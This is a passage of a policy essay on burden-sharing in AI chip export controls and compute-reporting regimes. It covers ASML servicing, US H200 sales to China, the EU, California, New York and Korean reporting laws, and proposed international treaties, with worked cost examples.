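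Jetten calls it "a fundamentally wrong principle" for Washington to have power to intervene in foreign companies. Omroep Brabant's *Kamer schrijft opvallende brief aan collega's in Washington over ASML* describes a letter in which the Dutch parliament warns Congress that the bill replaces partnership with coercion. These objections concern the method more than the aim. They would carry less weight if the danger were immediate, because a country whose supplies were about to arm an attack would have little ground to insist on sovereignty over its repair services.

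The demand is hardest to defend as a general practice. Chip production crosses many borders, and several countries make something that the others cannot do without. American chipmakers, for example, need ASML's machines, and Jetten would not say whether his government might use the machines as leverage. If each such country claimed authority over every product that contained its parts, companies would face conflicting orders. China's decree is already a step in that direction, since its countermeasures may reach companies outside China. A company might then lose its American suppliers if it services a plant, or its Chinese customers if it refuses.

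So the demand has some support where a particular plant is probably making chips for serious wrongdoing, local engineers could not soon replace ASML's, and the American government shares the cost. A ban covering memory plants in general, backed by the threat of American penalties, would not meet several of these conditions.

### When the state applying pressure has loosened its own controls

Sjoerdsma complained in parliament that allies face new restrictions while the United States sends very advanced AI chips to China. "That doesn't add up," he said. His complaint is relevant to whether the United States is the right country to demand these restrictions, and perhaps to whether anyone should believe its reasons for doing so.

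American officials have a partial answer. On servicing, the United States already does what it asks of the Netherlands, so it seems to satisfy Hoesch's rule that no state may coerce others to do more than it does itself. But it no longer seems to satisfy the rule if one counts everything the two countries do to limit China's computing power. Chipmaking machines matter mainly because of the chips they make, and an H200 sold to China is already a finished chip, so the United States is in no position to lecture the Netherlands about servicing while it allows such sales.

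American sales can also count as backfilling. If Dutch restraint keeps China from making 100,000 AI chips a year, and American companies respond by selling it 40,000 of equal power, then *b* is 0.4 and the Dutch burden per chip denied to China rises by two-thirds. If the Americans sold 90,000, that burden would be ten times what it would be without American sales. Nvidia's decision to stop selling licensed H200s reduces this backfilling for now, but the company could reverse it, and the licensing policy that allowed the sales is still in place.

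The loosening is also evidence about the danger, since a government that believed H200s would soon cause a catastrophe would not normally allow their sale in exchange for a quarter of the proceeds. In a Bureau of Industry and Security press release, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler said that controlled sales would strengthen the "American technology ecosystem". One can defend that view on security grounds, because customers who depend on American chips have less reason to develop their own. But if dependence is a good reason to sell China an advanced chip, it is at least some reason for the Dutch to let ASML's engineers keep repairing the machines on which China's chip plants depend.

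The American double standard partly reflects a division within the government. The Trump administration allowed the H200 sales, and members of Congress who opposed them are among those pressing for tougher rules. The same defence package contains the AI Overwatch Act, which aims to stop sales to China of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months. Blackwell chips are a generation ahead of the H200, so the act would apparently leave the January policy in place and reduce the double standard without ending it. Allies have to deal with the resulting policy, whichever branch is responsible.

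The Netherlands still has any duty it owes to third parties. If what a plant produces puts people at serious risk, American inconsistency doesn't justify continuing to service it, unless American sales are so large that stopping would be pointless. Unlike Stemplowska's Slacker, which could have done the work itself, the United States cannot do all of it, because no American company can withdraw ASML's engineers. The United States could withhold more of its own chips, but its claim that it needs Dutch help is partly true.

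A conditional offer would put the United States in a better position to ask allies for controls. The House text lets the United States lift its controls on an ally's exports once the ally adopts matching ones, and requires the United States to reimpose them if the ally later weakens its rules. The ally gets no similar release if the United States loosens its own controls. Congress could add one, so that an ally's limits on servicing would lapse whenever American companies sold China chips as powerful as those the limits were meant to stop China from making.

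## Compute reporting with gaps in membership

Withholding chips limits how much AI training a country can do, whereas reporting laws only make public authorities aware of it. Officials who know about a model can ask what it is capable of before many people depend on it, and can warn other countries if the answer is alarming.

### Who must report in December 2026

The European Union has the clearest reporting duty. *Article 52* of its AI Act requires a company to notify the European Commission within two weeks of its general-purpose model meeting the compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that it will. Above that threshold, the EU presumes that a model carries systemic risk, which roughly means a risk of large-scale harm. The Commission may update the figure, according to its *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). Developers usually plan their computing in advance, so the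 Commission can receive the notice while training is still under way. The Act applies to any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever it trained the model.

California's SB 53 has a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times as high, and does not require developers to report training runs themselves. They must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists loss of control of a model among these incidents, if it causes injury or major property damage. According to the California Legislature's digest of the law, large developers must also send the office summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. The office may therefore learn of an unreleased model, but only indirectly.

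New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the insurance publisher IRMI gives its threshold as 10²⁶ operations. Before developing, deploying or operating a model above that threshold in New York, a large developer must file a statement with the state's Department of Financial Services. The Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* says that the statement identifies the company and, if it is closely held, its owners. The filing therefore discloses a developer rather than a particular training run. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says that whether a developer counts as large now depends on its revenue, not on its computing costs as in the earlier version. A start-up with billions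 of dollars in investment but no revenue could apparently train an enormous model without filing.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Developers of the most advanced models trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP must manage the risks and submit the results to the science ministry, though the government promised not to fine anyone for at least the first year.

The United States has no comparable federal duty. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A June 2026 order led instead to a voluntary framework that gives the government priority access to the most advanced models. The framework is confidential, and in September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) urged Trump to publish it. Until he does, allied governments cannot easily tell what American officials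 are learning or whether they would share it.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is also voluntary. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia promised to control the risks of their models, have an internal team check the controls, hire an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge of this work. Trump called the accord morally binding, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it provides no government-appointed auditor or common testing method. The auditors answer to the company's own board, so a signatory could keep every promise without telling any government about a training run.

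No international treaty requires states to report large training runs or to make their companies report them. In February 2026, the American delegation to a summit in India spoke of rejecting global governance of AI, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July. In September, the G20 countries issued *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), which opens with what AI can do for productivity, competitiveness and growth. No state can yet stay out of a reporting regime or default on one, so any duties of compliant states would arise under a regime that governments may or may not build.

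### What members can and cannot make up for

When a state stays outside a compute-reporting agreement, the members cannot make up for its missing reports, however rich or willing they are, because reporting more about their own training runs does not reveal the outsider's. Refugee resettlement is different, because other states can provide the places that one state does not.

Members could still require cloud providers, which rent out computing power, to report foreign customers who train large models. The 2023 American order directed the Commerce Department to propose such a requirement, and the department published a draft in January 2024. These reports would close part of the gap, because some developers in non-member states train their models on chips in member countries.

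Chip tracking gives rougher information. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would take 7.3 days to perform 10²² FLOP under fairly favourable conditions. At that rate, about 1,170 H100s would reach the EU's threshold in 100 days, and about 11,700 would reach California's. If records show that a company in a non-member country has bought 2,000, officials know that it could pass the EU's threshold in that time but not California's. The records don't show whether it has trained anything. Officials will also underestimate the company's capacity if it has smuggled chips or bought some from a domestic maker.

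If member states lower their domestic reporting thresholds, they learn about more of their own developers' training runs but not about runs in non-member states. A rule like the EU's, which covers everyone who sells in a member's market, works better because it also applies to developers from non-member states who want customers there.

Some runs would stay hidden even if every country joined. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) points out that the EU's AI Act excludes systems meant only for military, defence or national security use, and that other countries have similar exclusions.

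### An example with five jurisdictions

Suppose five jurisdictions have all the world's computing power. A has 50 per cent, B has 20, C has 15, D has 10 and E has 5. Each year 100 training runs pass the threshold, spread across the jurisdictions in proportion to their computing power. All except B join a reporting regime, and each member requires reports from its own developers. B's companies carry out the 20 runs in B and rent chips abroad for six more, four in E and two in A. They sell the models from those six runs only in B.

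The members host 80 runs but receive reports on only 74. Recalculating shares, which works for refugees, would not help here. Because the members hold four-fifths of the weight, each would have to supply 1.25 times its share, and A would owe 62.5 reports although it hosts only 50 runs.

Suppose also that eight of the runs in B belong to companies with customers in member countries. The table shows what each measure would add, along with invented costs.

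| Measure | Hidden runs it reveals | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from every developer that sells in a member's market | 8 | $8 million |
| Reports by cloud providers on foreign customers | 6 | $30 million |
| Tracking chips sold to B | 0, but it gives an estimate of B's capacity | $60 million |
| A threshold one-tenth as high for members' own developers | 0 | $20 million |

The measures in the top two rows would bring the number of visible runs to 88. Companies that sell only in B carry out the other 12 there, and none of the measures in the table would reveal them. To learn about those runs, the members have to persuade B to join or rely on spies and whistleblowers.

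The sales rule costs $1 million per run revealed, and cloud reports cost $5 million. The second figure assumes that customers do not move. If A introduces the duty and E does not, the two runs in A will probably move to E, and A will lose two customers and learn nothing. Cloud reports therefore depend on E's participation, even though E has only a twentieth of the computing power.

If E introduces the duty as well, B's companies may take their work home. That would be difficult, because B would need 30 per cent more computing power for the six extra runs, and members might be refusing to sell it chips. Cloud reporting therefore works better alongside export controls. If E still lost $50 million a year in rent and the members divided the loss in proportion to their computing power, A would pay $31.25 million, C about $9.4 million, D $6.25 million and E about $3.1 million. That seems fairer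 than leaving E with the whole loss, sixteen times its share, because B's companies happen to rent its data centres.

### Certifying jurisdictions

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international organisation that would certify jurisdictions instead of companies. To earn a certificate, a country might have to license developers who train models above a threshold such as 10²⁴ FLOP, and data centres with more than, say, 1,000 suitable chips. The data centres would have to account for the chips they buy and report customers who train frontier models. A small country without the necessary experts could ask the organisation to inspect its companies.

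Certified countries would refuse to import products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell specialised chips to those countries. Aviation already works a little like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits how well each country supervises its airlines, and the American regulator can ban a country's airlines if the country falls short of ICAO standards.

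In the weaker version, each member decides whether to restrict trade. The stronger version makes the restrictions a condition of certification, so a country that supervises its own developers perfectly but still trades AI products with B would lose its certificate. Punishing outsiders is usually a burden that every state would prefer to leave to others, and Trager and colleagues see the stronger version as a way around this problem. They concede that it would take more political will to launch, and that the departure of one important country might lead others to leave in turn.

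So when others stay out, members do not have to report more than before, but they must give up trade. If they accepted this condition when they joined, the other members are entitled to hold them to it, as they would be under a treaty clause on shortfalls. But the import ban would be hard to apply, because so many companies now use AI to write software and design products that customs officers could rarely tell whose model had contributed to a car. A ban on selling access to the model would be less ambitious, but officials could enforce it.

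### A treaty to halt the largest runs

The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues goes much further. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that AI far more capable than people at every mental task would probably cause human extinction. Members would have to report any training run above 10²² FLOP and get written approval from both US and Chinese inspectors before starting it. The treaty would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Some well-known models already exceeded that limit in 2025, so the treaty is meant to stop AI development as well as monitor it.

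The draft requires less of ordinary members in their dealings with non-members than one might expect. They would normally have to refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking machines to non-members. Companies from non-member countries could still rent chips in member countries, because inspectors would be monitoring those chips anyway, though Scher and colleagues suggest that members could end this access if necessary. The draft encourages members to help detect dangerous work in non-member countries but does not oblige them to, on the grounds that states able to spy on such work already have every incentive to do so.

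The draft would allow members, but not require them, to respond to an outsider's dangerous project with sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes. Members could not retaliate against a state that used these measures properly. The members of the governing council, initially only the United States and China, would pay for the regular budget. A small compliant state would therefore lose some sales and have to tolerate enforcement by others, while the two largest powers would do most of the extra work.

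That division fits shares based on capacity, but it gives those two powers much authority over everyone else. The draft treats a strike on an outsider's data centre as self-defence. Many lawyers would dispute that if no attack were imminent, and an outsider that doubts the danger would call the strike aggression. Scher and colleagues accept that governments currently lack the political will for such an agreement. They sketch one possible path to it, in which the United States and China would first make joint declarations and limited disclosures, and later notify each other before training runs above agreed thresholds. The two governments could take these steps without deciding how to treat other states.

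### Reporting on foreign cloud customers

Suppose the other members insist that E make its cloud providers report on foreign customers. E may answer that it has done its share because all its own developers report. Whether E is right depends on how the regime defines each state's share. If each state must make the large runs on its territory visible, E still has four runs to report, and even Miller could accept that other members may enforce that duty. If each state answers only for its own developers, E would be taking up slack left by other states by reporting those four runs.

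The territorial definition seems better. Only E's officials can inspect data centres in E, whereas a developer can change its nationality by registering a subsidiary. The duty is also easier to justify, because E would be supervising activity in its own territory, not doing B's work. People whom a dangerous model could harm might be entitled to that supervision, even if AI risks in general fall short of dire need. Rival cloud providers that want E's customers are not entitled to it.

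The duty has to be clear enough for a provider to follow. A provider knows how many chips a customer rents and for how long, but it may not know what the customer uses them for. A customer with 1,500 H100s for 100 days could train a model with about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP or use the chips to answer questions from the public. Providers could follow a rule more easily if it required them to report the amount of computing rented and the customer's own account of its purpose, rather than guess the purpose themselves. The regulator would also have to add up each customer's rentals across providers. A customer that rented 700 H100s from each of three providers for 100 days would stay below the EU's threshold at each but reach 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total. Trager and colleagues mention the risk of splitting a run this way.

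Force would achieve little against one provider country if customers could move to another. It would achieve more if the main provider countries acted together, and an offer to share E's losses might make force unnecessary. E could hardly call its share of the cost unreasonable at $3.1 million a year, but it might at $50 million.

The United States would be an awkward enforcer. If it demanded that Malaysia report on Chinese customers, Malaysia could point out that federal law requires no comparable report from American developers. California's law is only a partial answer to that objection, because it does not require notice of a training run either. The EU would have better standing because it already requires such notices from companies that sell in the EU, including European ones.

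Most foreign customers are doing nothing dangerous, and if governments generally reported on one another's companies, the practice could easily turn into commercial spying. To limit that risk, the duty should cover domestic and foreign customers alike and record the scale of their work but not its content. With those limits, the demand meets most of the tests for an enforceable duty.

### Disclosing trade secrets

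With B outside, the other members might ask A's developers to explain how they train their models. The request has some basis, because tracking chips shows roughly how much computing power B's companies have, but not how capable a model they could train with it. The best available evidence of that is what A's developers achieve with the same amount.

Existing laws protect such secrets. California lets developers remove them from documents they publish, according to ZwillGen's *Artificial Intelligence*, and the safety reports they send to the state are exempt from its public records law. Officials may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), which does not list foreign governments among the recipients.

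Trager and colleagues would leave supervising companies mainly to their own governments, partly because staff of an international body might learn technical secrets and pass them on. Some states are thought to have obtained technical secrets through the International Atomic Energy Agency this way. Scher and colleagues would let inspectors see all the code and data for a reported run but not take copies away. Scher and colleagues can ask for this much disclosure because their treaty also bans research into better methods. The same disclosure would be far more dangerous in a regime that only requires reports.

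A leak could make the gap worse. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2. If B's companies obtained a secret that saved as much, they could do with 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP what used to take 10²⁶. Over 100 days, that would take about 1,600 H100s instead of 11,700. A data centre of that size is much easier to hide, so by leaking the secret, the members would have made their own chip tracking less useful.

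The burden is also hard to share. A government can compensate E for lost rent, but nobody can restore a secret once competitors have it, or know in advance what it will be worth. So the demand fails on both its effect and its burden, even if A owes the others some help in judging the danger.

A narrower demand is much more likely to succeed. A's developers could report when a run took place, how large it was, and which dangerous abilities their tests found. If a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP is found to be good at breaking into computer systems, other governments need to know, and they can prepare for a similar model from B without knowing how anyone built it. The people at risk have a plausible claim to that warning, but not to the training method.

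### Lowering the threshold at home

There are good reasons to set the threshold below 10²⁶ FLOP. Scher and colleagues report that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling threefold each year. At that rate, matching a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train would take only about 1.1 × 10²⁵ two years later, and a law that kept the 10²⁶ threshold would not cover the new model. They estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a prominent Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below every reporting threshold now in law.

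These reasons would apply even if every country joined, so a lower threshold that rests on them is part of every member's fair share. If C argues instead that A should lower its threshold because B reports nothing, the conclusion does not follow, because A's additional reports would describe smaller runs in A. Those reports might help officials interpret evidence about B, but that is a weak reason to force hundreds of small developers to file them.

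The burden would also fall on different people. Large companies already have lawyers who prepare reports, whereas a university laboratory or a young company might be reporting for the first time. At $50,000 each, 400 extra reports would cost $20 million a year. If the additional paperwork also drove five of the members' larger runs to B, the members would see 69 runs instead of 74. The duty C imposed to make up for B's failure to report would then have increased the number of larger runs that go unreported in B.

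A member could cover some of B's runs by applying the lower threshold to every developer that sells in its market. A Chinese company offering a model like DeepSeek-R1 in Europe would then have to report it. This demand is different because it puts part of the burden on the outsider's companies.

The EU already imposes lighter duties on developers of models trained with less compute. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act* treats a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and took more than 10²³ FLOP to train. The developer of such a model must publish a summary of the training material, among other things, but does not have to submit the notice required at 10²⁵ FLOP. Requiring a brief notice for medium-sized runs and fuller reports for the largest would address the problem of falling thresholds with less burden than one strict rule for everyone.

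### Whether members' companies are undercut

Developers in member countries may object that reporting puts them at a disadvantage against rivals in B. The strength of this objection depends on what the law requires. In its 2024 explanation of the Act, the European Commission estimated that training a model at the Act's threshold costs tens of millions of euros. If a run costs €30 million and the notice costs €60,000 to prepare, the notice adds 0.2 per cent to the cost, which few developers would move abroad to save.

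Advance approval is a heavier burden than reporting. A developer that has rented chips for 100 days and must keep them another 30 while it waits for inspectors pays 30 per cent more rent. Its rival in B may also release a model first. The burden of duties that follow from a notice, such as extra tests and stronger security, is somewhere between the two, and companies may reasonably count these duties when they complain about reporting.

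Moving is also harder than the complaint suggests. If developers wanted to transfer ten of A's 50 runs to B, B would need 50% more computing power. It would have to build data centres, find electricity and obtain chips that the members might refuse to sell. A company with a small run can threaten to leave more credibly than one with a huge run, and governments most want to know about the huge runs.

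The sales rule removes much of the disadvantage within the members' markets, because B's companies must report there too. It does not protect a member's company that competes for customers in B. That company may lose sales to a rival that spends nothing on reports, and the loss grows if B's absence leads the member to add further duties.

The objection is a poor reason for excusing a member from an ordinary notice, but a good reason for limiting or sharing the cost of any further duty, especially one that raises costs at home and reveals nothing about activity abroad. New York will charge large developers a proportionate share of the state's cost of administering their disclosure statements, which is reasonable for supervising their own models. If a government has to collect extra reports because other countries collect none, taxpayers should probably pay for the extra reports, since they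 benefit everyone the warnings protect.
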